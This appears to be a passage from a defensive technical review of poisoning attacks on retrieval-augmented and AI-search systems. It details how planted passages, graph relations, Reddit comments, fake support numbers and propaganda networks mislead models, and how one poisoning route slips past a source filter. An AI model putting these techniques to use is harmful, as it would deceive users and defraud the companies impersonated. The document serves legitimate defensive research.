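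Broader sources such as Wikipedia cover more claims, but not all of them. *LLMpedia* (2026) presents an encyclopaedia that language models wrote using only what they had learned in training, and compares it with Grokipedia, xAI's AI-written encyclopaedia. Wikipedia lacked the information to confirm or refute 13.3% of the claims from LLMpedia and 19.1% of those from Grokipedia. The comparison also measured how closely the articles resembled Wikipedia's, so the subjects presumably had Wikipedia articles, and its coverage of more obscure subjects would be worse.

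*LLMPEDIA* (2026), a later paper on the same project, gives the nearest figure for web searches limited to well-regarded sites. Under strict source-quality rules, 28.2% of its "frontier" subjects had no usable evidence on the web.

| Source of evidence | What it had to settle | Share it could not settle |
|---|---|---|
| Yingyan He's table of verified values | Building-regulation questions | 55% |
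| Wikipedia | Claims in LLMpedia | 13.3% |
| Wikipedia | Claims in Grokipedia | 19.1% |
| Web pages that met strict quality rules | "Frontier" subjects in LLMPEDIA | 28.2% |

These shares measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the sources. They also understate the problem for long answers. If Wikipedia can settle each claim with a probability of 86.7%, and the claims are independent, it can settle every claim in a ten-claim answer only 24% of the time. The true figure is probably higher than 24% because real gaps tend to cluster in obscure subjects, but many answers would still contain at least one unverified claim.

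The average coverage of a verified knowledge base overstates its protection against an attacker who can choose the target, because an attacker who knows what it contains can pick a question it doesn't cover. Databases of professional fact-checks have the same weakness. They cover claims that are already circulating, so they won't include a false claim that an attacker invents for one question.

The thesis provides evidence that the model's own confidence is an unreliable fallback when the store has no relevant entry. Yingyan He asked the model to rate its confidence in each answer from 1 to 5. With an unpoisoned corpus, 91.4% of the answers rated 5 were correct. After text poisoning, this fell to 61.6% across all 150 questions and to 11.9% on the 75 questions under attack.

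A better option is to show the answer with unverified claims marked, or to send the user to the original document. This works for a building designer who can open the regulations and look up a stair width. It helps much less if another program acts on the answer.

### Three defences on building regulations

The thesis also compares an approved corpus, a fact table and a citation check in one system. Yingyan He registered the hypotheses and pass marks before running any attacks, so the criteria could not be chosen to suit the results. The corpus consisted of a merged volume of official building guidance and an official manual to the regulations. LightRAG split them into 850 passages and extracted a graph of 12,113 entities and 22,751 relations.

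The 150 questions mostly asked for a number, and 93 of them concerned life safety. An attack on a question succeeded if, in at least two of three attempts, the answer contained the attacker's value, omitted every correct value and wasn't a refusal.

*Text poisoning* followed PoisonedRAG, with five planted passages per question. It succeeded on 33 of the 150 questions (22%), but the damage was wider, with the correct value missing from about six answers in ten. Even a single planted passage was cited every time. Planting five instead of one raised the poisoned share of cited passages from about 22% to 42%, but correct passages remained in the prompt, which may explain why the success rate was well below PoisonedRAG's 97%.

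*Graph poisoning*, adapted from GRAGPoison, targeted entities that appear in more than one part of the regulations, such as hot water, and planted false claims about where a rule applies. It succeeded on 22 questions. The thesis's hypothesis was that graph poisoning would do better than text poisoning. Text poisoning did better, but the difference wasn't statistically significant after correction for the number of tests, so it doesn't show that graphs resist poisoning.

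The defence had three layers, which the operator could switch on separately:

- The *manifest filter* gave a passage a trust score of 2 if its document and hash were on the approved list, and −1 if not. It combined this score with the passage's similarity to the question and a test for outliers, so that unlisted passages ranked too low to reach the model.
- The *fact table* removed relations from the retrieved part of the graph if they contradicted a verified value.
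- The *citation check* used an NLI model to compare each sentence of the answer with the passages it cited. Unless the passages supported the sentence and none contradicted it, the system replaced the answer with advice to consult the original text.

The next table gives the results under graph poisoning, with 72 poisoned questions and 78 unpoisoned ones. Refusals count as wrong answers.

| Layers in use | Attack success | Refused, poisoned questions | Correct, poisoned questions | Correct, unpoisoned questions |
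|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7% | 0% | 42.1% | 89.7% |
| Manifest filter | 2.3% | 0% | 85.6% | 92.3% |
| Fact table | 16.7% | 0% | 44.9% | 87.2% |
| Citation check | 4.6% | 72.2% | 4.6% | 15.4% |
| Manifest filter and fact table | 1.9% | 0.9% | 84.3% | 91.0% |
| Manifest filter and citation check | 0% | 76.9% | 19.4% | 32.1% |
| Fact table and citation check | 4.6% | 68.5% | 6.9% | 17.9% |

With all three layers on, no attack succeeded, but the system refused 79.6% of the poisoned questions and answered only 16.7% correctly, down from 42.1% with no defence. Adding the citation check cut accuracy on unpoisoned questions by 58 to 74 percentage points compared with no defence.

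The manifest filter was the only layer that clearly helped. None of the planted documents were on its list, so it didn't have to recognise false claims. In one defended run, none of the 2,876 passages that reached the model came from the 360 planted documents. The same check would apply to almost any attack that adds new documents to this corpus, whatever they contain.

In a separate test on an unpoisoned index, the filter caused no measurable loss of accuracy. The margin of error allowed a loss of up to 4.64 points, just inside the five-point limit in the registered plan. Another version of the filter lost 32 points. Both versions used an outlier test that penalises passages ranked highly by only one of LightRAG's search methods, but the worse version used a different graph search for the comparison. The approved list can't have caused the loss, because every passage in the unpoisoned index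 came from an approved document and got the same trust score.

The fact table made no measurable difference. It covered only about half of the questions, and it removed only relations from the graph, so the planted passages still reached the model. The planted text also made claims about where rules applied instead of contradicting the numbers in the table, so this result is weak evidence against fact tables in general. A table that checked the final answer, as in the stair example, would at least have caught a wrong number for a question it covered.

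The citation check failed because it couldn't confirm most true sentences. In the main set of runs it never found a contradiction, and every refusal occurred because it judged that the evidence neither supported nor contradicted the sentence. LightRAG cites whole files, so the NLI model had to compare each sentence with many unrelated passages. More precise citations might reduce the refusals.

They wouldn't stop the check from approving false answers that the cited passages support. Without the manifest filter, 115 wrong answers passed the citation check, and 110 of them cited a planted passage. The NLI model's average confidence was higher for these than for correct answers (0.74 against 0.64) because the planted passages did support what the answers claimed.

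The experiment never tested the defences against the text-poisoning attack, although the original plan included this test. It also used only one language model, a corpus of two documents and questions written by the researcher. The approved list could be complete because the corpus was so small, but a list for a system that needs thousands of sources would leave out more of what its users want.

### How excluded text reached the prompt

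Yingyan He then tested how the manifest filter affects an honest document that isn't on the list. The test used a genuine 2026 amendment to the fire-safety guidance and 20 questions whose answers depended on it. The system answered 3 correctly without the amendment, 16 when the amendment was in the index and on the list, and 17 when it was in the index but not on the list. Leaving the amendment off the list did not seem to reduce the number of correct answers.

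The reason is that the filter blocked only passages from the amendment. The amendment's wording still reached the prompt through LightRAG's graph descriptions for 14 of the 16 questions where this could be measured.

A language model writes these descriptions when LightRAG indexes a document, and LightRAG merges descriptions from different documents without recording their sources. The manifest filter runs later, when a user asks a question. By then, the descriptions already contain the amendment's wording, and the filter doesn't inspect them because it ranks only passages.

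LightRAG indexes honest and malicious documents in the same way, so planted text took the same route. With only the manifest filter on, 5 of 216 answers still gave the attacker's value, and none of them cited a planted passage. None of the 450 answers from the unpoisoned index met the criteria for a successful attack, so the poison must have had some effect. Yingyan He captured the whole prompt three times for each of two such questions from a later run. In all six prompts, the false claim was in the graph descriptions but not in the passages.

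The operator can block this route by applying the approved list before indexing, so that the language model never reads an unlisted document. This would also exclude the honest amendment, and the system would probably do about as well as it did without the amendment, with 3 correct answers out of 20. The original filter didn't reveal this loss of accuracy because it failed to exclude the text.

Turning off the graph would also close the route, but it wouldn't stop poisoning through passages. When Yingyan He had LightRAG search only passages, text poisoning reduced accuracy from 91.5% to 70.7% among the answers given to the attacked questions.

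### Answering directly from structured facts

Structured lookup keeps retrieved documents out of the prompt. A language model translates the question into SPARQL, the standard query language for many public knowledge graphs, and the database returns the matching entries. For the care-home stair, the query would select the minimum width where the building type is "residential (institutional)" and the stair serves up to 150 people. The model then only has to report the result, 1,000 mm.

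A planted web page can't change that result, but a badly written query can still produce a wrong answer from true facts. If the model selects the row for assembly buildings, the database returns 1,100 mm, which is the wrong width for a care home. Yingyan He lists this confusion as a known mistake on the stair question.

An *ontology* can catch some bad queries. It defines the types of things in a graph and the relations each type can have, so a program can reject a query that asks for the birthplace of a protein. *What Does an Ontology Catch?* (2026) uses seven models to compare ontologies that were curated by experts, generated by language models or derived from the data. Its main test is on UniProt, a public database of proteins. An ontology check of this kind wouldn't catch the mistake about the stair, since both rows contain valid stair widths.

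Structured lookup also covers less than an approved corpus. An approved guideline can explain why a rule exists or when an exception applies, but a database contains only what someone has entered in its fields. Structured lookup works best for narrow questions with exact answers, such as measurements and dates.

### False facts in the graph

All of these uses of a knowledge graph assume that its contents are correct. *RAG Safety* (2025) studies an attacker who inserts a few false triples into a graph that a RAG system searches. According to the thesis's summary of the results, the system retrieved false triples for most of the attacked questions, but the model used them in only about half of those answers. The model could reject a false triple because it also had its own knowledge and perhaps other triples to draw on.

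A fact store or structured lookup could be more exposed. If someone changes the stair entry from 1,000 mm to 800 mm, structured lookup will report 800 mm. A fact store will do more harm, because it will approve the planted claim and reject a correct answer drawn from the official guidance. Even random errors matter. FAITH's performance fell when Zhou and colleagues deleted 20% of the concepts in the UMLS, or added false relations equal to 20% of the existing ones.

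Attackers don't always need permission to edit the graph. GRAGPoison, designed by Liang and colleagues, plants text to create false relations, along with supporting relations that make the false ones more likely to be retrieved. The thesis also cites 2025 work in which changing only a few words of the source text distorted the graph enough to mislead later answers.

Some attacks are meant to make the system useless rather than to promote a particular falsehood. Xu and colleagues list one called UKPA, which damages so much of the graph that the system cannot answer legitimate questions.

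A graph can also change what a system retrieves without containing an obviously false passage. The thesis describes a 2026 paper by Fei and colleagues on graph-based memories for AI agents. An untrusted change to the links can alter which records the system selects, even if every selected record has a valid origin. Operators therefore have to control who can add links as well as documents.

Expert-run graphs are harder to edit, but many take facts from published research. In *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models* (2024), Yang, Xu and colleagues investigated whether an attacker could use a language model to write malicious text that corrupts graphs built from the medical literature. Checking each triple against its source paper wouldn't reveal this attack, because the paper would contain the same false claim.

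## How reputable sources are used to carry false content

An attacker can poison a medical graph through the research literature because the graph's builders trust journals. Any defence that trusts a document more because of where it appears has the same weakness. Source priors, reliability scores and credibility labels usually apply to whole websites, even though a website can have millions of authors.

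Suppose a forum has a million answers, 99% of them accurate. One planted answer lowers the forum's reliability score by less than one part in a million, but a retriever may return that answer for an obscure question.

False content can acquire a good site's reputation in several ways:

- *User posts.* Anyone can open an account on Reddit or edit most Wikipedia pages.
- *Compromised accounts.* Someone who steals a trusted contributor's password can publish under that person's name and record.
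- *Expired domains.* When an organisation stops paying for its web address, a stranger can buy it, along with the links and ratings the old site earned.
- *Repetition.* An honest outlet repeats a false claim that its staff believe.

None of these requires the patience of a source that earns trust by voting honestly and betrays it later.

### Expired domains and timed edits

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini et al., 2023) showed how cheap two of these routes were, though it studied training data, not retrieval. The publishers of some large image datasets distribute only a list of web addresses, and each user downloads the images separately. By the time a user does so, some of the domains have expired, and a new owner can serve different images. Carlini and colleagues calculated that about $60 would have bought enough domains to control 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M,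 two widely used datasets.

Their other attack exploited Wikipedia's periodic snapshots, which many developers use for training. Volunteers revert most vandalism quickly, but a snapshot taken before the revert preserves it. The schedule was predictable enough for an attacker to time edits just before the snapshot. The 6.5% estimate that Zou and colleagues cited comes from this attack.

Carlini and colleagues recommended publishing a hash with each address so that users could reject altered files. For Wikipedia, they suggested taking the snapshot in a random order or giving volunteers time to revert bad edits first.

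AI search reads pages through a search engine's current index, so an attacker no longer has to get an edit into a snapshot. The edit can affect answers as soon as the search engine has indexed it. But reverting the edit takes effect at the next indexing, whereas a snapshot keeps the bad edit permanently. Hashes are less useful for live pages because every legitimate update changes them.

Expired domains are still a danger to any operator with a list of approved or highly rated sites. A signature shows that a domain has changed hands only if the operator has kept the previous owner's public key. With did:web, whoever buys the domain can also replace the key, so the operator has to detect the change some other way.

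### Short additions to pages that agents often read

*Deep-research agents* run many web searches for each question and write a report with citations. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) found that different searches on a topic often returned the same few user-written pages, so running many searches may not dilute a text planted on one of them.

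Researchers ran 176 questions on 11 topics, including cancelling a broadband contract and choosing antivirus software, through three open systems and two commercial ones. To simulate an attack on the open systems, they picked one frequently retrieved page per topic and added about 13 words promoting an invented product or business to its search excerpt.

| System | Share of citations that were user-written pages | Reports naming the invented entity, all runs | Same, counting only runs that returned the altered page |
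|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 16.9% | 30.7% | 50.6% |
| STORM | 18.6% | 37.1% | 48.6% |
| OmniThink | 18.9% | 21.7% | 37.8% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 12.1% | Not tested | Not tested |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 0.4% | Not tested | Not tested |

The paper's headline success rate of 38–51% comes from the last column. Over all runs, the rate was 22–37%, because the searches often didn't return the altered page. Altering three pages per topic raised this overall rate to 33–46%. When the agents received full Reddit threads instead of excerpts, the planted text made up less than 4% of what they retrieved, but 18–31% of all reports named the invented entity.

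Zhang and colleagues didn't alter any live site. Their software intercepted the search results on the way to the agent and added the words only if the search had returned the page. They couldn't do this with the commercial systems, and they considered it unethical to publish false content to test them. The citation shares therefore measure how much Gemini and OpenAI's agents relied on user-written pages, but not how easily a planted comment would mislead them.

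The study also didn't measure how long planted comments remain retrievable. Moderators might delete a comment before a search engine indexes it, or the page might drop out of the results. The open systems used GPT-4o-mini, which is now an old model. The study is mainly about Reddit, which supplied 54–71% of the user-written pages retrieved. Wikipedia, Quora and three other platforms together supplied less than 9%.

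The success rate varied by topic. When the altered page came up, 45–100% of reports recommended an invented roadside-assistance service, but at most 30% recommended an invented cryptocurrency. Zhang and colleagues suspect the model is more sceptical of unknown cryptocurrencies. For weight-loss supplements, the altered page never came up, apparently because other sources, such as health authorities, dominated the results.

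After Zhang and colleagues released a draft, moderators of a Reddit community on medical supplements reported that they were already dealing with such attacks. The researchers then tested 460 questions adapted from posts in related communities. Most of the questions were about substances with little authoritative evidence. Co-STORM recommended a nonexistent compound in 10% of its reports.

Blocking eight user-content platforms stopped the simulated attack. It also reduced the average number of pages per question from 12.5 to 10.2 and lowered the automatic grader's score from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. The small drop in score may understate the loss, because the grader mostly measured writing quality, and Zhang and colleagues warn that blocking also removes real expertise. A perplexity filter would have made things worse, because the planted text was more fluent than ordinary comments.

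### Real posts and data voids

Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, published invented material on live platforms. They first collected 17,211 citations from ten AI-search services, including ChatGPT, Google's AI search and several Chinese services. For each service, ordinary users could publish on six to ten of the ten most-cited domains.

They then posted articles containing distinctive markers so that they could recognise their own material in the answers. Within seven days, eight of the ten services had cited an article about a concept that didn't exist before the experiment. Only three cited articles on an opinion question that other people had already discussed.

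| Topic | Services that cited the articles | Later answers citing an article | Later answers containing a marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 8 of 10 | 62.9% | 32.2% |
| Invented product | 3 of 10 | 36.4% | 4.7% |
| Existing opinion question | 3 of 10 | 18.8% | 3.5% |

The percentages cover only services that had cited an article on the topic, from the day they first did so. Over the whole week and all ten services, 17.5% of 1,004 answers cited an article and 7.5% contained a marker. A citation often had no visible effect on the answer, particularly for the invented product.

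The choice of site made a large difference. In five matched comparisons, articles appeared in a service's answers sooner when they were on platforms it often cited than on platforms it rarely cited. A website that the researchers hosted themselves remained uncited after a week, even with 40 posts. The services may have trusted the often-cited platforms more or indexed them faster, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

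Frequent citation doesn't show that a source is accurate either. Baidu's service, Wenxin, gave Baidu-owned sites 13.7 times the share of citations that the other services gave them. An operator that used citation counts as a source prior would copy such preferences.

Placing false content on a reputable site can also be cheap. Liu and colleagues paid a marketing company $14 to publish content about an invented research topic, and one service cited a resulting post within an hour. This casts doubt on any trust anchor that assumes it is hard to get content onto a well-regarded platform, though a single purchase doesn't show how often the method works.

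The contrast between the invented concept and the opinion question illustrates a *data void*, a subject on which little reliable material exists. A false page on such a subject has few competitors, so it may not need to be on a reputable site. In 2026, the BBC reporter Thomas Germain tested this by publishing a false article about himself on his personal website, which gets little traffic. He told Scientific American, in *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, that the article ranked technology journalists by how many hot dogs they could eat, based on an imaginary contest in South Dakota. Germain reports in *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI* that both ChatGPT and Google then told people he was the champion.

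Several anchors would have favoured the false article. A signature would have been valid because Germain really wrote it, and author-level reputation would have helped it because he is a professional technology reporter. Requiring confirmation from a second, independent source would have stopped it, but would also block true statements that appear on only one page, such as a village hall's opening hours. A system could instead tell the user that the claim comes from a single article by the person it flatters.

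### False support numbers

In September 2026, the security company Vigilance Security described a fraud campaign it calls Dark Sourcery, which plants false support numbers, email addresses and login pages where chatbots may find them. ilSoftware.it's *Dark Sourcery colpisce 374 aziende manipolando le risposte dei chatbot* reports that the campaign impersonated at least 374 companies, including airlines and banks, and notes that this figure comes from Vigilance Security rather than an independent count.

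Vigilance Security's head of research said the attackers combined forums, social networks and reviews with sites that seem authoritative, including those of universities and public institutions. If an operator assigns priors by domain, a fraudulent PDF on a government site gets that site's high prior.

Counting how many sources agree wouldn't help either. According to Kurir's *Pitate ChatGPT za pomoć, a on vas može poslati prevarantima*, researchers found tens of thousands of pages with false contacts, login links or software updates. They called some of the numbers and reached people posing as support staff. Nobody knows how many customers have fallen for the scheme.

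Gizmodo reported that Aurascape, another security company, had found a similar fraud, in which scammers got their phone numbers into answers from Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews. In April 2026, the operator Virgin Media O2 warned its customers about false numbers in AI tools and search results, according to ISPreview's *Virgin Media O2 UK Warn AI Tools Directing Customers to Fake Support* (2026). A telecoms operator has less reason to exaggerate this threat than security companies, which have an interest in publicising threats.

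An official directory is a good source for a company's support number, because the company decides what that number is. Tech Edition (2025) checked three numbers that Google's AI results gave for Swiggy, an Indian delivery company. One was only for new business partners, and the other two weren't in any official directory. A system that took contact details only from the company's own site or an official register could have left out those two. The directory would also have to record what each number is for so that the system could leave out the partner number.

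The system still has to find the right company site, and a fraudster may have registered a similar address. Wikidata lists official websites for many organisations, but volunteers can edit it. For UK banks, the Financial Conduct Authority's register is a safer source because it identifies authorised firms and gives their contact details. Small businesses without such an entry would get less protection.

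### Networks of sites built to influence chatbots

The Pravda network copies pro-Russian material across many websites instead of relying on the reputation of one good site. NewsGuard counted about 150 sites, and *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (Axios, 2025) reports that they repost material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. Researchers at the American Sunlight Project call the suspected aim "LLM grooming", which means publishing propaganda so that language models will absorb and repeat it (*Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*).

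How well this works is disputed. In March 2025, NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. According to figures quoted by infoDOCKET (2025), the chatbots repeated the claims in 33.55% of answers, debunked them in 48.22% and gave no real answer in 18.22%.

*LLMs grooming or data voids* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) found much less repetition. The researchers gave four chatbots 13 prompts about Kremlin-linked claims, from locations in Manchester and Bern. According to a University of Technology Sydney article (UTS, 2025), 5% of answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked disinformation sites. The article also describes an informal check in which ChatGPT and Copilot rejected two false claims NewsGuard had identified and linked to fact-checkers.

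The studies used different chatbots and prompts, so the gap between 33.55% and 5% doesn't show that either measurement is wrong. NewsGuard chose claims the network was known to have spread. Such claims are useful for finding failures but unlikely to represent everyday questions. Thirteen prompts are also too few to estimate a general rate reliably. Both studies are at least about a year old, and the chatbots have changed since.

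Alyukov and colleagues attribute the references to Kremlin-linked sites to gaps in the available information, not to successful manipulation. If they are right, publishing good material on neglected subjects may help more than hunting for hostile sites. But both explanations can apply. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, deliberate publication worked best on subjects that nothing else covered, and a propagandist could look for such subjects. The experiment isn't evidence that the Pravda network does this.

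A low rating for each site would remove much of the network's direct influence if raters kept up with new domains. Giving all the sites one combined vote would stop them from corroborating one another. Neither measure would catch a claim after it had spread to other outlets. Lawfare describes how claims from Storm-1516, a Russian disinformation operation, pass through so many layers that they eventually appear in search results. By then, the page a chatbot reads may be by an honest author at an outlet with a good record.

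### Matching the anchor to the case

The studies above didn't test external anchors against these incidents, so the following comparison rests on how each anchor works.

| Case | Most useful anchor | Anchors that would fail or favour the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Planted comment promoting an invented business | Independent confirmation, a business register, or the author's record | Proof that the page came from Reddit; Reddit's overall reputation |
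| Wikipedia edit timed for a snapshot | Review of the page revision | Wikipedia's overall reputation |
| Post from a compromised account | Proof of origin, if the thief lacks the author's signing key | The author's record; the site's reputation |
| Expired domain under a new owner | Proof of origin using the old owner's key | The site's reputation |
| Hot-dog article | Independent confirmation | Proof of origin; the author's professional record |
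| False support number | Official directory | Number of pages that agree |
| Pravda network | Site-level reputation, with sites grouped by owner | Number of sites that agree |
| False claim repeated by honest outlets | Independent confirmation traced to the original evidence | Site-level and author-level reputation |

Independent confirmation appears often, but it's among the harder anchors to automate because a system has to establish where each source got its information, and news stories often omit this. For the invented business, the system might only need to check for an address and a registration, but a false account of a battle may have no comparable record.

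### Choosing what to rate

An operator can assign reputation to a domain, a section of a site, an author or one revision of a page. A narrower unit separates good content from bad more accurately but needs more checking.

If a source is right 90% of the time, checking 100 independent statements estimates its reliability with a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 100), or three percentage points. A single score for a whole forum would take 100 checks at that precision. If the forum has 50 sections and 20,000 authors, scoring every section would take 5,000 checks and scoring every author would take two million. Many of those authors will never make 100 checkable statements.

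Scoring each section of a source separately can be a reasonable compromise when sections have different standards. A newspaper's opinion pages differ from its news reports, and Reddit's communities have their own moderators. Zhang and colleagues cite Corsi and colleagues, who found that highly organised communities did much more to moderate misinformation, while others consistently upvoted content from low-credibility sources. However, a section-level score gives a new account the credit earned by the section's regular members.

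To rate authors with little history, an operator can adapt the Beta reputation rule so that it starts from the section's average p₀ instead of 0.5:

estimated reliability = (r + m × p₀) / (r + s + m),

where r and s are again the numbers of right and wrong statements, and m sets how much the average counts. With p₀ = 0.9 and m = 10, an author who was right five times out of ten gets (5 + 9)/20, or 0.70. A new author gets 0.90, which is exactly the inherited trust that an attacker wants. The operator can avoid this by starting newcomers at a lower value, but honest experts who post only once will then get little weight.

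An account's age and popularity are poor substitutes for checking its statements. According to Liu and colleagues, commercial promoters routinely use tools to build up an account's history and generate artificial engagement. An author's record also can't show whether the author or someone who stole the account wrote the latest post.

Page revisions are the narrowest unit. Wikipedia keeps a public history of each article, so a system could use an older revision that other editors have had time to correct. This would have kept much brief vandalism from reaching users, though it would also have delayed genuine news. But a revision can survive because nobody has checked it. Zhang and colleagues mention the "Zhemao hoaxes" on Chinese Wikipedia, in which one editor wrote hundreds of fake articles on Russian history that went undiscovered for over a decade.

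An operator could have people review particular revisions of pages and record their hashes. Reviewing all of Reddit would be impossible, but deep-research agents tend to retrieve the same pages for related questions. This makes them vulnerable, and it also reduces the number of pages to review. Across the 11 topics in the Cornell study, Co-STORM retrieved only 54 user-written pages for more than one question on the same topic. Reviewers could read those 54 pages and have the system ignore later comments until someone had checked them. The reviewed copies would miss recent advice, and an attacker could move to a page that is retrieved less often, where a planted comment would reach fewer users.

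## Keeping trust records current: new documents, withdrawn sources and disputed ratings

Trust records go out of date. A source that passed every check last year no longer deserves its score if the publisher has replaced the guideline, the website has changed hands or a thief has stolen the signing key. New sources may deserve trust but have had no chance to earn it. An operator needs rules for both cases, and a way to decide whose ratings to follow when people disagree.

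### Sources with no history

Suppose a flood hits a small town, and the only detailed reports come from a website that a resident set up that morning. An attacker could set up a similar site with false evacuation advice. Neither site has a track record, so the operator can't use reputation to tell them apart. The operator has four main options.

| Policy | What an attacker has to do | Effect on breaking news | Effect on small publishers |
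|---|---|---|---|
| Block sources that aren't on an approved list | Get onto the list or take over a listed source | Missing until a listed outlet reports it | Excluded until someone reviews them |
| Quarantine new documents | Pass the review, or wait if there is none | Late by the length of the hold | Admitted late |
| Give new sources a low starting weight | Plant several documents, or target a question nobody else answers | Available, but loses to established outlets that disagree | Admitted, but seldom decisive |
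| Require a known source to sponsor the newcomer | Deceive or take over a sponsor | Available if the site already has a sponsor | Depends on their connections |

A quarantine helps only if somebody examines the documents during it. A one-day hold would have delayed the $14 marketing post that an AI-search service cited within an hour, but the service could have cited it the next day unless a reviewer had caught it. Reviewers also have to keep up with new documents. If 500 arrive each day and reviewers clear 400, the backlog reaches 3,000 after 30 days, and a new document then waits more than a week.

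Low starting weights fail if the system adds the weights of new sources together. If a system used the hand-set priors described earlier as voting weights, three unknown sites at 0.35 each would outweigh a peer-reviewed paper at 0.95. The operator can prevent this by capping the combined weight of all unproven sources at, say, 0.5. When no established source covers a question, the system could then still take an answer from the flood website, but it could also take one from the attacker's site.

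Sponsorship works best when sponsors lose some of their own reputation for errors made by the sources they vouch for. Suppose a press association with 95 correct statements out of 100 vouches for a local paper, and the operator counts a quarter of the paper's errors against the association. If the paper publishes 20 planted articles, the association is charged with 5 more errors, and its score falls from 0.95 to 95/105, or about 0.90. This gives sponsors a reason to be careful, but it may also discourage them from vouching for anyone they don't know well.

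A site's appearance is poor evidence that it is a small local publisher. Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026) quotes a NewsGuard audit of 12 partisan websites that pose as local news outlets, six left-leaning and six right-leaning. Seven chatbots cited at least one of the sites in 48.2% of 168 answers, and only one answer mentioned that the source was partisan. NewsGuard based its questions on stories the sites had recently covered, so the figure doesn't describe ordinary use. Still, an operator that gave a high starting weight to every site that looked like a local newspaper would have helped these sites.

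The policies can also vary by subject. A hospital can refuse unproven sources on drug doses, while a news assistant can report the flood website's claims and tell the user that nobody else has confirmed them.

### Authentic documents that no longer apply

A document's signature stays valid after its advice goes out of date. Suppose the health agency whose guideline gives a maximum dose of 40 mg publishes a new edition on 1 March that lowers the maximum to 20 mg from 1 June. The old edition still has a matching hash, a valid signature and a reputable publisher. It may also rank higher than the new one in a search because its wording is closer to the question.

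The operator needs to store several dates with each document: when the publisher issued it, when it takes effect, when it stops applying, and when someone last checked it. At time t, the system should use only documents for which

effective date ≤ t < end date.

On 1 May the correct answer is still 40 mg, so a rule that always prefers the newest document would give the wrong answer. From 1 June, the system should keep the old edition but use it only for questions about the past, such as whether a dose prescribed in 2024 was within the limit at the time.

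The operator should accept a document as a replacement for another only if the original publisher, or an authority the operator recognises, has signed the replacement. The fabricated building amendment showed that a document's own claim to replace another can be false.

An attacker who controls a mirror site can also exploit genuine old documents. The site can keep serving the 40 mg edition after June, and every signature check will succeed. Software developers call this a *freeze attack*. The Update Framework, a design for secure software updates, counters it by having the publisher regularly sign a short-lived statement of which files are current. If the hospital's latest statement expires on Friday and the hospital can't get a new one, it knows its copy may be out of date.

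Most publishers don't provide such statements, so operators have to recheck documents themselves. If changes happen at random times, the operator notices them after half the interval between checks, on average. Suppose an operator has 10,000 documents, and 500 of them change each year. About 20 will be out of date at any moment if the operator checks every 30 days, and about five if it checks weekly.

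An expiry date limits the damage when rechecking fails. A strict system stops using a document once that date passes, while a lenient one keeps using it with a warning. The strict rule is safer for information about drug doses, but if reviewers fall behind, it will remove correct documents and leave planted ones with less competition in search results.

### A trusted source that changes hands

Reliability scores have a similar delay. Suppose a source has given 95 correct answers out of 100 when someone hijacks it, and its next 20 answers are false. Its lifetime score is still 95/120, or 0.79, while a score based on only the last 20 answers would be 0.

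A third method keeps a running score and gives recent results more weight:

new score = 0.95 × old score + 0.05 × latest result,

where the result is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a false one. The table compares these rules and a window of 100 answers. The last column gives the standard error for an honest source that is right 95% of the time, which shows how much its score would vary by chance.

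| Method | Score after 20 false answers | False answers before the score falls below 0.5 | Chance variation for an honest source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime average, starting from 100 answers | 0.79 | 91 | 2.2 points |
| Last 100 answers | 0.76 | About 48 | 2.2 points |
| Last 20 answers | 0 | About 10 | 4.9 points |
| Running score | 0.34 | 13 | 3.5 points |

The methods that react fastest are also the noisiest. If an operator suspends any source whose score over the last 20 answers falls below 0.85, an honest source that is right 95% of the time has a 1.6% chance of being below the line at any moment. With 1,000 such sources, about 16 would be suspended at a time by chance. With a window of 100 answers, there would almost never be any.

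Short windows also make it easier to attack an honest source's reputation. This source has one real error in an average window of 20, so an attacker needs three false complaints upheld to lower its score to 0.80. With a window of 100 and the same cutoff, the attacker would need 11.

An operator can use the short window to trigger a temporary hold and a human review, and the long record to set the source's usual weight. A long run of errors is particularly strong evidence of a problem. If a source is right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, the chance that any five given answers are all wrong is about one in three million. Real errors can share a cause, such as one mistaken report, so a reviewer should check for that before concluding that someone has hijacked the source.

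All of these methods count checked answers, not days. If an operator checks one answer a week, a window of 20 covers almost five months. RA-RAG's weights don't change at all until the operator repeats the estimation. The operator can also let old evidence fade with time, so that a source nobody has checked drifts back towards the default for new sources:

score after t years = default + (last score − default) × 2^(−t/h),

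where h is the half-life. With a default of 0.5 and a half-life of one year, a source that last scored 0.95 falls to 0.61 after two years without a check. This limits what the buyer of an expired domain inherits, but it also penalises an honest specialist journal that appears twice a year.

A new domain registration, an unfamiliar signing key or a sudden change of subject can appear before any false answer does, and any of them can justify suspending a source's old score until someone has looked at the source. Checking for these signs will not catch a hijacker who changes one fact on one page and leaves everything else alone.

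### Revoking keys and retracting documents

When a publisher discovers that someone has stolen its private key, it *revokes* the key by announcing that others should stop accepting it. The publisher should also state when the theft happened, which may be long before the discovery. If a thief took the key in June and the publisher noticed in August, the operator has to distrust everything signed with it in between, including genuine documents. The publisher can restore trust in the genuine documents by signing them again with a new key.

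A system that checks signatures only when it admits documents will miss the later revocation of a stolen key, because the thief's documents are already in the index. The operator has to recheck stored documents when a revocation arrives, or check the key's status each time the system retrieves a passage. The operator also needs a rule for when the revocation list is unavailable. An attacker who can block access to the list can shut down a system that then rejects everything, or keep using a stolen key in a system that accepts everything.

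When a journal retracts a paper, it usually publishes a short notice that doesn't repeat the paper's claims, so a retriever looking for text about a drug's side effects may return the paper without the notice. The operator should therefore store the retraction as a status attached to the paper's identifier. Crossref, which registers identifiers for scholarly papers, makes a large database of retractions freely available.

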